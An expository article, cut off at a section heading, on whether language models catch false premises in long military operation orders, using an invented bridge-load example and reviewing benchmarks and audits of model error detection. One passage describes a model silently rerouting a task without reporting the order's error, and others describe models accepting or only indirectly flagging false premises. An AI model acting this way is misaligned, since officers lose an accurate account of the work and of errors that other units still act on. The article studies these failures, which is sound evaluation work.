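# Detecting false premises buried in long operational planning documents

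## Operation orders and the false premises they can carry

A military headquarters uses an operation order to tell its units what to do. Staffs have begun to give whole orders to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to ask for summaries, task lists and draft orders. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did this with its division's order during an exercise that three of the brigade's officers described for the Modern War Institute. Language models will often correct a user whose short question rests on a false premise, meaning an incorrect assumption built into the question. It is much less clear whether they detect a false premise on page 140 of an order, and whether they flag it when the officer asked only for a task list. No public study appears to have measured this on real operation orders.

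Part of the reason is presumably that armies classify or restrict most of their real orders. Public military tests measure something else. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) built on military doctrine, scores models' judgement in written scenarios. The models did better at identifying facts in a scenario, such as a stated constraint, than at resolving ambiguity or weighing competing values. That is mildly encouraging for using a model to find a weight limit in a text. But a scenario written for a test is much tidier than a division order, and a test question already directs the model to what it should consider.

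### What an order contains

Armies that follow the American and NATO pattern write an order in five paragraphs, in a fixed sequence. *Situation* describes the enemy, friendly forces, terrain, weather and local civilians. *Mission* gives, in a sentence or two, who does what, when, where and why. *Execution* is usually the longest and contains the commander's intent, the concept of the operation and the tasks for each subordinate unit. *Sustainment* covers supply, transport, maintenance and medical care. *Command and Signal* covers who commands, from where, and over which communications.

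Most of the factual claims in an operation order are in its first paragraph. The third paragraph is mostly instructions, which cannot be true or false but can presuppose something false. "Cross the river at the northern bridge" assumes that there is a northern bridge, that it is still standing, and that it can bear the vehicles crossing it. A reader who checks only the declarative sentences in an order will miss these premises, which are arguably the worst ones to miss because troops act on them directly.

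The detail goes into annexes, attachments that each cover one function. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) has sample formats for 21 of them, lettered from A to Z with gaps. Annex A sets out the task organization, or which units work for whom. Annex B covers intelligence (the enemy, terrain and weather), C the operation itself in more detail, D artillery and other fires, E protection, and F sustainment. Annex G covers engineering, including bridges, obstacles and the state of the roads, and H covers signal. Later annexes cover civil affairs, host-nation support, contracting and distribution. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has superseded these formats, so the letters and headings in a current order may differ.

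Different staff officers are responsible for different annexes. The engineer officer describes the bridges while the operations staff draws the routes, and the format alone does not require them to check their work against each other's. Annex writers may also omit whatever the main order already contains, to save length. A fact may well appear in only one place, while the sentence that depends on it appears elsewhere, in another officer's wording.

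Operation orders vary widely in length, and some run to hundreds of pages. A 2011 brigade order for an operation called Clean Sweep, mentioned in a Small Wars Journal article, is towards the short end at 21 pages with its annexes. The U.S. Army's 2014 appendix of annex formats is more than a hundred pages long before any details are filled in.

An order also changes over time. A headquarters typically sends a warning order first, a short early notice that lets units start preparing. It then sends the full order, followed by fragmentary orders, which usually contain only the parts that have changed. Briefing slides, intelligence summaries and reconnaissance reports arrive alongside these orders. After a few days, there may be no single document that contains the current order. An officer, or a model given the whole packet as one block of text, then has to reconstruct it by applying the changes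 to the original.

Staffs do all this reading under time pressure. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) advises each headquarters, when levels of command plan one after another, to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. Those subordinates then base their own orders on the one they received, so a mistake the brigade staff misses is likely to reappear in the orders its battalion commanders sign.

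### Facts and assumptions in planning doctrine

The U.S. joint planning manual, quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), distinguishes facts from assumptions. It defines a fact as "a statement of information known to be true", such as the verified location of friendly or enemy forces. An assumption is a supposition about the present situation or future events that planners treat as true because they lack the facts.

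NATO's manual describes how staffs then turn a fact into a task. Planners write down a "factor", which must be information known to be true and relevant to the operation. From the factor they draw a deduction, and from the deduction a conclusion that calls for action. In NATO's own example, the factor is that the available seaports can handle only limited traffic. The deduction is that the ports are inadequate for rapidly deploying large heavy forces, and one conclusion is to send enabling troops ahead to expand the ports' capacity. If the factor is wrong and the ports are adequate, the conclusion still goes into the plan as a task for an engineer unit. The reasoning has probably been dropped by the time the task reaches that unit's order, so the reader sees a task with no visible error.

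NATO accepts an assumption as valid only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners may not use an assumption to avoid a critical problem, for instance by assuming away an enemy capability or assuming successes their own side is unlikely to have. They check each assumption against the risks they have identified and record any new risk it raises. If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff has to plan a branch, an alternative course for that contingency. Planners can also ask a reconnaissance team in the theatre to confirm the key assumptions.

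Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions* tells staffs to record their assumptions, track each one until someone confirms or disproves it, and where possible send them to higher headquarters for validation. *MDMP & Risk*, a U.S. Army article on the Army's planning process, recommends keeping the list short by generally including only assumptions that, if false, would make the plan much harder or open up a much better opportunity.

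According to Marine Corps University, assumptions appear in operation plans but not in operation orders, because during execution an assumption becomes a risk. The Civil Air Patrol, the U.S. Air Force's civilian auxiliary, teaches the same rule: "Orders contain facts. Plans contain assumptions." The rule is sensible for writers, since a company commander needs to know what to do and can do without an account of what headquarters was unsure about. But it makes errors harder for a reader to find. If the staff never confirmed an assumption before the plan became an order, the assumption can remain as a flat statement or as the unstated basis of a task, without the label that would have invited doubt.

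A false premise is a wrong statement that an order presents as settled. Much of an order is uncertain without being a false premise. An intelligence officer's estimate that the enemy will most likely defend the ridge is a forecast, and everyone reads it as one. The commander's intent is a decision. An assistant (a language model that staff use to read, summarise or draft planning documents) that objected to each of these would quickly become useless.

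### One bridge and four kinds of false premise

The example that follows is invented. A brigade is to attack across a river. In paragraph 3 of the brigade order, the staff gives a battalion of 60-tonne tanks the task of crossing by the bridge on Route Amber before dawn. Annex G has a table of crossing sites, and in that table the engineers rate the same bridge for 40 tonnes. (Real engineers in NATO armies use a load class number, which is not quite a weight in tonnes. Plain tonnes keep the arithmetic visible.)

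A task that sends a tank battalion across a bridge looks ordinary, and so does a passage describing a bridge with a 40-tonne limit. Together they form a cross-section contradiction, a conflict between two distant parts of a document, neither of which is wrong on its own. The false premise is the task's unstated assumption that the bridge will hold.

Small changes to the packet turn this into three other problems. In every row of the table, the bridge's true capacity is 40 tonnes and a tank's true weight is 60 tonnes.

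| Kind of false premise | What the order contains | What the rest of the packet contains |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts general knowledge | The battalion's main battle tanks "weigh 16 tonnes each" and cross by the Route Amber bridge | Annex G rates the bridge for 40 tonnes; no document gives another weight for the tanks |
| Contradicts another part of the order | The 60-tonne tanks cross by the Route Amber bridge | Annex G rates the bridge for 40 tonnes |
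| Overtaken by a newer document | The 60-tonne tanks cross by the Route Amber bridge | Annex G rates the bridge for 70 tonnes; two days later a fragmentary order lowers the rating to 40 after a flood, and leaves the tanks' route as it was |
| Supported by nothing in the packet | The 60-tonne tanks cross by the Route Amber bridge, "which carries 70 tonnes" | Annex G has no entry for this bridge, and no report mentions its strength |

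To catch the 16-tonne tank, a reader only needs to know roughly what a modern main battle tank weighs. This kind of error is the closest to a false premise in a short question, so results from short questions should carry over to it best, leaving aside the effect of the surrounding pages. However, the reader's own knowledge may be out of date. A model that learned about a piece of equipment before its latest refit could object to a correct figure.

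To use the 40-tonne rating in Annex G, the reader needs both passages, has to realise that they concern the same bridge, and has to know that a rating is an upper limit. In a real packet, the engineers might list the bridge by number or grid reference while the operations staff calls it by the name of the route, and then only a map or an overlay connects the two. Even then, the reader cannot be sure which passage is wrong. Someone may have typed 40 for 80, and engineers sometimes let a vehicle that exceeds the rating cross under special controls. A useful report therefore describes the conflict, cites both passages, and includes a question for the engineer officer, because the evidence does not support a confident claim that the order is impossible.

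In the flooded bridge example, the order and its annex agree, so a reader who compares only those two will find no problem. The reader also needs to see the fragmentary order, compare dates, and know which document governs. Taking the newest date is a decent rule of thumb, but it can fail because a slide from this morning may repeat a figure copied last week. If the fragmentary order is missing from the packet, even careful reading won't reveal the problem. An assistant could at most point out that the bridge rating is several days old and that the plan depends on it.

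Detecting the unsupported 70-tonne figure requires a different kind of reading, because there is no second passage to compare it with. A reader has to search the whole packet, find no support for the figure, and know that an engineer's assessment should have been there, because brigades do not normally send tanks over a bridge without one. An unconfirmed planning assumption looks the same once the order no longer labels it as an assumption. Strictly, the reader can conclude only that nothing in the packet supports the figure, not that it is false.

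That last kind also carries the greatest risk of false alarms. An order is full of statements with no support elsewhere, and most of them need none. The attack is at 0400, for example, because the commander chose that time. An assistant has to distinguish such decisions from claims about the world that somebody should have checked. *ARMOR 2025* gives some reason to worry about this, since its evaluation found models that invented rules or constraints when asked to justify an action. Such a model might also report a weight limit that no document contains.

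### Finding, recognising and reporting

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text it has received and patterns it learned in training. Engineers measure context length, the amount of text a user gives the model at once, in tokens. In ordinary English, four tokens make about three words. At 500 words a page, a 21-page order is about 14,000 tokens and a 300-page packet is about 200,000. The true figures are probably higher, because grid references and abbreviations break into many tokens.

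Several current models accept a packet of that size in a single input. But some tools split the packet into passages and give the model only those that seem to match the request, so the model may never receive the bridge table.

Suppose it does, and the officer asks the model to list the tasks for the tank battalion. For the officer to learn about the bridge, the model has to do three things. It has to find the relevant statements, which are the task in paragraph 3 and one row of a table in Annex G. It has to recognise that together they are a problem, by inferring from "60 tonnes" and "40 tonnes" that the tanks should not take this route. Then it has to report the problem without being asked. Here, flagging a statement means telling the user in the output that this particular statement is wrong, contradicted or unsupported.

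If the task list doesn't mention the bridge, a reader can't tell from it which of the three went wrong, and the remedies differ. If the model never processed the table, a shorter packet or a better search might help. If it processed both numbers but didn't connect them, the weakness is in reasoning. If it made the connection but left it out of the task list, the instruction is the first thing to change.

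More specific questions can partly separate the cases. "What load does the Route Amber bridge carry?" tests whether the model can find the limit, while "Can the tank battalion cross there?" also tests whether it recognizes the conflict. But the second question directs the model to the relevant bridge and battalion, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have noticed the conflict while compiling a task list. The question is also of limited use in practice, because an officer who knew enough to ask it would have little need for the answer.

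Reporting differs from the other two because a model can fail at it while doing exactly what the user wanted. The task list would correctly include the crossing at Route Amber, because that is the battalion's task. Below, "task focus" means a model's tendency to report only what it was asked for. Some task focus is desirable, since officers would soon stop reading caveats if an assistant added one to every line. But one extra sentence about the bridge takes only a few seconds to read, and leaving it out could put a tank in the river or stall the battalion on the near bank at first light.

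A model can also be too helpful and fix an error without reporting it. It might notice the rating and write the battalion's task with a different crossing that bears 70 tonnes. The list would then describe a workable move, but the officer would not know that the brigade order contains an error. Every other unit, and whoever is directing traffic at the Route Amber bridge, would still be working from the original order.

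## Tests that put the false premise in a short prompt

Researchers have mostly tested false premises in prompts of one or two sentences. The model hardly has to search for the error in a prompt that short, because the premise is in the sentence it has to answer. It still has to recognise that the premise is wrong and report it. The best models now usually do both when a question is absurd. They do worse when the premise includes a number they need for a calculation, or when it is part of a request for finished text, and both situations are normal in staff work on an operation order.

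### Early question sets and MultiHoax

In 2023 Shengding Hu and colleagues published FalseQA, a set of questions whose false premises most adults would spot at once, such as how many eyes the sun has. The false premises in two other sets from that year were less obvious. CREPE used real questions from Reddit, including one that wrongly assumes power plants store electric current. (QA)² included assumptions whose truth can change over time, such as one about when a television season would reach a streaming service. Similarly, an assumption about an order can become true or false when the order is amended.

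Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) reported in *MultiHoax* that newer models handled FalseQA's questions easily, and built a harder set of 700 questions in which the error appears only after the reader combines two facts. A language model drafted the questions, and human reviewers selected and corrected them against Wikipedia. One question is which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle title at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried it at Rio in 2016, where the only Iranian to win men's freestyle gold, Hassan Yazdani, wrestled at 74 kg. The model has to choose among three real wrestlers and "I do not know", which is the only answer counted as correct.

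In February 2025 the best of six models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, chose "I do not know" for 46% of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro did so for 29%, GPT-4o for 23%, and three small open models for between 5% and 19%. Random guessing would give 25%. Shafiei and colleagues then asked the models why they had chosen that option, and counted only the cases where a model answered that the question contained false information. No model then exceeded 26%, and Claude fell to 23%. GPT-4o rose from 23% to 25%, which would be impossible if the second count included only questions where it had first chosen "I do not know", so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

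Those models are nearly two years old, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. The structure of the questions is still useful, because a model has to combine the facts about the tank and the bridge at Route Amber in the same way. But a model has to know Iranian wrestling results to pass MultiHoax, so a low score may only show that it lacks that knowledge, whereas the brigade's packet contains both numbers the model needs.

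### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench (2026) contains nonsensical questions written in real professional vocabulary. Version 2 has 100 questions, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics (petergpt, *BullshitBench v2*). Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it cannot work. One legal question is about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution, which is not something lawyers measure.

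Three language models grade every answer, and the project averages their grades. The grade is "clear pushback" if the answer clearly rejects the broken premise, "partial challenge" if it points out problems but still works with the premise, and "accepted nonsense" if it treats the question as valid.

Clear-pushback rates vary widely between developers. In early 2026 Arena, Gostev's organisation, reported rates from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Anthropic's models took the top 11 places. Alibaba's best Qwen model reached 78% and the best Grok model 67%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% and Mistral Large scored 2%. In a September 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, the best model scored 95%.

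High scores are recent. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time. Not every later release has improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, below its predecessor, and in May 2026 the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially challenged 39 and did not effectively challenge 27. Arena concluded that developers can train this behaviour and that model size alone does not produce it. DeepSeek V3.2's result fits that conclusion, since it is larger than the Qwen model that beat it by 65 points.

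The grades measure how a model replies as well as what it notices. Ashita Orbis, in a critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*, reanalysed 8,000 of the published answers and found that under the grading rules a model gets no credit for identifying the nonsense if it then helps anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring scheme on it. All three judges gave this answer the lowest grade. Orbis searched for explicit phrases of this kind and found them in about 6% of the answers graded as accepted nonsense. A text search is imprecise, but the share is small enough that most of the failures are probably real.

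An officer who asks for a task list wants the list and a sentence flagging the problem with the bridge. Under BullshitBench's grading rules, that answer would probably count as a partial challenge at best, so the rates for clear pushback may understate how often a model would tell the officer something useful.

Longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings and found that more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made little difference in 6. This is partly because several models wrote longer answers after reasoning, and the judges mark an answer down when its helpful part outweighs the objection. This effect is partly a quirk of the grading, but an officer can also overlook an objection in the middle of a long answer.

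A larger difficulty is that nonsense is easier to object to than an ordinary mistake. A nonsense term like "Fiduciary Intensity" is suspicious on sight, but a bridge "which carries 70 tonnes" sounds plausible even if the figure is wrong, because many bridges do carry that much.

### Premises that a model can calculate with

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether a model is less likely to question an unsupported premise when the premise is useful. Madiraju added one unsupported statement to the question in each problem from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. In one example, the problem gives no price. When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that it has no financial information. When the question instead adds that Jones sells each item for 3 dollars, the same model multiplies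 14 by 3 and answers 42.

The experiment had a 2×2 design. The added statement either supplied a usable quantity or did not, and it concerned either a person named in the problem or someone absent from it. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and every model received all of them. The second factor controls for the possibility that models flag unfamiliar names rather than unsupported facts.

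Madiraju ran four models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters. He counted a response as flagged if it stated that the question could not be answered from the information given. He separately recorded whether the response supplied an answer, so a response could do both. The table gives the results for people named in the problem.

| Model | Flagged, unusable premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, unusable premise | Answered, usable premise |
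|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Across both kinds of person, models flagged the false premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use it. The drop was smaller in the larger model of each family, but did not disappear. The largest model also ran in a compressed form on different software, so size alone may not explain its smaller drop.

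Madiraju scored the responses by matching text patterns. A check of 40 responses showed that his first rule for detecting answers had missed many, mostly in the usable condition. He rescored all the responses, which made the effect larger. He acknowledges that 40 responses are too few to rule out other scoring errors.

His most important caveat is that the models may not have done anything wrong. The added statements were unsupported, but he did not show that they were false, and nobody told the models to reject facts introduced in the question. Accepting a premise such as "given that each costs 3 dollars" and doing the sum is normal, legitimate conditional reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that models check less when they have usable material, but it does not show that they fail when asked to check.

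This caveat is harder to apply to an order, where a model should accept the commander's choice of 0400 but not an unsupported bridge rating. Because nearly every figure in an order is there for someone to use, the usable condition is the better guide to how models will treat those figures.

Two smaller experiments come closer to a real contradiction. In the first, Madiraju either asked about a missing fact or asserted it as a premise. On GSM8K, all three models flagged the asserted version less often. On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 95% of the questions but only 53% of the assertions, while the two Qwen models flagged almost all of both. Some responses attributed the invented premise to the passage. A planning summary with the same error could mislead an officer by citing Annex G for a bridge rating that appears only in the task paragraph.

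In the second experiment, Madiraju changed one number in a partly worked solution to a wrong value that the model could check against the original problem. Gemma-4-E2B flagged the wrong number only 34% of the time. When the number was near the end of the working, the model reached the correct answer in 35% of cases, compared with 98% when he deleted the number instead. The model recalculated the number when it was missing, but usually not when it was wrong. This is the closest of his tests to the 40-tonne bridge, but it used only one very small model.

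Instructing a model to check each question before answering can make its responses worse. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, accuracy on ordinary answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and correct rejection of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so it doesn't show that such instructions fail in general, but it is a good reason to test a checking instruction before putting it in a staff template.

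### Premises inside a request for finished text

A person can also state a false premise more or less confidently and attribute it to different sources. A 2024 study of health questions, summarised in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), found that models agreed with false claims more often when the user presupposed them more strongly. The surrounding request also matters, and some of the evidence for this comes from much larger models than Madiraju's.

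Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 300 false premises in two forms in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. The plain form was a short task, such as describing the features of Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch (the car launched in 2012). The longer form added some combination of background about the user, a required format or length, and an instruction to stick to the task. DeepSeek V3.2 corrected the Tesla date in the plain form. When the user also wanted formal prose for a literature review and nothing beyond the outline, the model described the 2008 launch as fact.

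| Model | Corrected, plain form | Corrected, longer form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |

The second column, where GPT-5.1 falls so sharply, is close to a worst case, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the longer form and counted a premise as suppressed if the model accepted it outright in any of them. In a separate test that combined all the added parts, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises as fact and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%. Those rates are probably closer to what an officer would see from a single request.

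The separate test also shows which additions increased outright acceptance. Background about the user raised it by an average of 0.4 percentage points across six models, a length limit by 8.9, and a mild instruction to add nothing extra by 10.1. All the parts together raised it by 32.6 points, more than the individual effects would suggest.

Stronger wording had a much larger effect. With only a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the premises. It accepted 61% at a level where the sample prompt told it not to verify the basics, and 87% at a level where the sample prompt asked for publication-ready text to paste into a paper. The sample prompts also differ in other ways, including the user's claimed expertise, so the figures do not show the effect of any single phrase. But staff officers do ask for text they can paste into an order, and often ask for no commentary.

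The results for the plain form are more encouraging. It gave the models a task without asking them to check anything, yet seven of the eight corrected more than 90% of the false premises. Having a task alone did not stop them from reporting errors. The restrictions on the output mattered more, and an officer can easily change those.

A model can also object so indirectly that the reader misses it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements in five languages. The researchers asked the models either to verify a statement or to recommend search terms or papers related to it. When asked for recommendations, the models pushed back in 65.3% of responses, often only indirectly, for example by calling a false statement an oversimplification. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. If the same tendency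 applies to military documents, models would scrutinize a signed order from a higher headquarters less than they should.

Responses to these requests averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained the objection. The researchers showed some of the responses to 300 people and then asked them to rate the false statements. Among English speakers who saw an explicit refutation, 47% of the ratings marked the statement as inaccurate. When the response pushed back only indirectly, the figure was 29%. These were paid online participants reading about unfamiliar academic subjects, and an engineer officer would know more about bridges, but a test that counts every hedge as a successful flag will still overstate how often readers learn that the premise is false.

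### The Order-Gap Benchmark

In planning, a premise passes through several documents, each written as if the previous one were settled. Oh and Attie (2026) built a similarly structured test, the Order-Gap Benchmark, in *Squish and Release*. ("Order" here means a step in a sequence of prompts, not a military order.) The benchmark has 500 chains of professional tasks in law, medicine, science and engineering. Each chain rests on one false premise, such as the claim that randomised trials are the only valid basis for causal conclusions.

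Each chain has five steps. The first is a direct question about the premise, and the second is a professional task that assumes it. The third attributes bad outcomes to the resulting framework, the fourth defends the framework against a challenge, and the fifth prepares formal litigation that treats the premise as established. Oh and Attie graded the responses by hand, counting a response as detection only if the model refused or corrected the premise before producing the work. A model that hedged and then complied failed.

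At the second step, the model detected the false premise in 52 of the 500 chains (10.4%). For several reasons, the experiment cannot support the conclusion that one layer of professional framing is enough to hide most false premises.

Oh and Attie tested only OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. They describe the gap as a difference between what the model catches when asked directly and what it misses later, but they never asked it directly. A model this small may not know the standards of evidence in epidemiology or the finer points of antitrust law, so the 10.4% does not separate premises it failed to recognise as false from those it recognised but did not challenge. Chen and colleagues did ask directly, which makes their comparison much stronger evidence about the effect of a task.

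The figures for the last step also conflict. Oh and Attie report 99.8% compliance in their summary, which would leave one detection in 500 chains. Elsewhere they write that compliance rises to 89.6%, but that was already the rate at the second step, where 448 of 500 chains had failed. A third figure is 7.4% detection, or 37 chains. Depending on which figure is right, the extra pressure nearly eliminated detection, left it unchanged or reduced it slightly.

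In a smaller sample, Oh and Attie describe 12 chains as confirmed detections at the second step, but they graded only eight of them as detections. Some of the premises are also matters of opinion, such as an absolutist reading of the First Amendment, so a model that works with one has not clearly made an error.

The design is still worth adapting for planning. Researchers could trace the bridge rating from a warning order to a brigade order and then to a battalion's task list, and ask the model about the rating directly in a separate session.

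### What the results predict about orders

A model that accepts the 16-tonne tank in a two-sentence request will probably also accept it in an order, since hundreds of surrounding pages are unlikely to make the error easier to recognise. A model that rejects it in the short request may still accept it in the order. The request should also resemble real staff work, because models can correct false premises far more often when answering plain questions than when writing text ready to paste into a document.

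Short tests predict much less about a contradiction between the order and Annex G. In most of these tests, the model has to recall the evidence against the premise, while in the order that evidence is in another passage. This could make the false premise easier to detect, because the model needs no prior information about the bridge, or harder, because it has to connect the two passages. None of the tests here includes an old bridge rating and a newer one that replaces it, so they give no direct evidence about a premise that a fragmentary order has made out of date.

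Madiraju's experiment is the nearest match for a figure with no support in the packet, but he did not instruct his models to rely only on the source. An officer can give that instruction. Madiraju left testing it for later work, so his results don't show whether it helps.

The differences between models may carry over to longer prompts better than the exact rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Qwen 3.5 models did well both on BullshitBench and in the longer requests of Chen and colleagues, and DeepSeek V3.2 did badly on both. The overlap is small, but it suggests that some models are generally more likely to object. A headquarters could reasonably use short tests to reject a weak model before spending time on a test with full orders.

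The largest omission is a measure of false alarms. All 100 questions in version 2 of BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on the user's own device, also includes ordinary questions. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and wrongly declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). If that false-alarm rate applied to each of 3,000 statements in a long order, the officer would receive about 20 false alarms.

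## Errors planted in long documents and models told to find them

Researchers test whether a model can find errors in long texts by inserting one in a document and asking the model to review it. They have mostly used scientific papers, which are public, detailed and fairly long. The best models of early 2026 found roughly 60% to 80% of the errors. These models were good at spotting numbers that disagree and worse at noticing that a paper misdescribes one of its sources. They sometimes failed to notice that researchers had removed a passage.

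### How a planted-error test works

Suppose Annex G of a brigade order rates the Route Amber bridge for 70 tonnes, so the 60-tonne tanks can safely cross. A tester changes the 70 to 40, gives the order to a model and asks for a review. Scoring is easy in principle, because the tester knows what is wrong and only has to check whether the review flags it. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the model flags.

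The tester also asks the model to review the clean copy of the order. A model that objects to the crossing in both copies has probably not compared the two numbers. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the model reports as wrong, and it means little unless the tester states what counts as an item. One false alarm per ten documents is a minor nuisance, but one per ten statements would make the review of a long order useless.

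A model can raise its detection rate simply by objecting more often, so a tester has to read the two rates together. Psychologists combine them in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

d′ is z(hits) − z(false alarms), where "hits" is the detection rate and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.25 and 10% gives −1.28. A model with 60% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. A model with 80% hits and 30% false alarms finds more errors but has a slightly lower d′, about 1.4, because it raises false alarms far more often. A model that flags at random has equal rates and a d′ of 0.

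Published papers contain errors of their own, so a copy with no planted errors is not necessarily clean. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Lovering and colleagues in which a large majority of the flags on unplanted items were genuine errors in the source papers. Evaluators therefore need to check each of these flags, because counting them all as false alarms would make a good model look bad.

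### Twelve reviewers and 357 planted errors

Very few of these tests include clean copies. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) does include them. It used 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, none longer than 20 pages, each with a clean copy and three altered copies containing four errors each. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors instead of 360.

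A language model wrote the errors, which were of four types:

- Numerical errors made figures inconsistent. One altered abstract gave the number of dwarf galaxies in a study as 140, while the body of the paper still said 14.
- Citation errors misstated what a cited paper had found, for example by turning an upper bound into a lower one.
- Mathematical errors changed an equation, such as by flipping a sign.
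- General errors ranged from a misspelled word to a contradiction between the abstract and the body.

Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The galaxy example, which was blatant, has much the same structure as the bridge problem, because two passages far apart contain numbers that cannot both be correct.

Six of the twelve reviewer systems were single calls to a language model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two prompts each. One was a one-sentence request for a referee report (an outside expert's assessment for a journal), and the other was almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two more systems used the same prompts with Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch files. Three were existing review tools, and the last was the researchers' own Skepthical, which divides the work among specialised agents.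 In an extra comparison, they tried a 471-word prompt that mainly listed the kinds of error to look for.

Three language models from different companies voted on whether each review had identified each error. To check the votes, one of the researchers judged 132 of the same cases, all from a single paper, without seeing how the models had voted, and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the models counted the error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

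In the table, "false flags" is the share of a model's flags on clean copies that the judges considered clearly false.

| Model | Prompt | Astrophysics: detected | Astrophysics: false flags | Machine learning: detected | Machine learning: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Short list | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
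| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short list | 52.5% | 19.3% | 65.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full instructions | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short list | 20.9% | 27.3% | 48.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full instructions | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 7.4% |
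| Claude Code | Short list | 53.1% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code | Full instructions | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 percentage points apart on both sets of papers. A headquarters that picked its model for reasons other than error detection could easily end up with one that misses nearly nine errors in ten. Two of the review tools, small open models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing, found less than 3% of the errors.

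Better instructions narrowed the gap. On the astrophysics papers, the full instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 36.7% to 53.3%. They changed GPT-5.5 by less than a point on those papers but raised it by 17 points on the machine-learning papers. None of these larger models lost detections when told what to check, although Madiraju's checking instruction had made a very small model worse.

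Much of the improvement came from the short list, which is useful to a staff because a page of instructions is far easier to write than 6,000 words. On the astrophysics papers, however, the short list also raised the share of false flags to between 17% and 27%, mainly because models wrongly objected to equations. Operation orders contain few equations, so the increase might be smaller there, but nobody has measured it.

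The share of false flags is the proportion of the model's objections that were wrong, so it cannot be used as the false-alarm rate in d′, which is the proportion of sound passages that the model flagged. The share can rise while the number of false flags falls. On the machine-learning papers, the full instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 but also cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so the share rose.

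For an officer, the count per document is probably more useful. Nine false flags in 15 papers is fewer than one per paper, which seems tolerable. But the judges agreed much less about false flags than about detections, so even this count is rough. The 69 flags also average nearly five per clean paper, and most of them concerned real or arguable flaws. In an altered paper, the reader would have to divide their attention between those flaws and the planted error.

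### Which errors the models found

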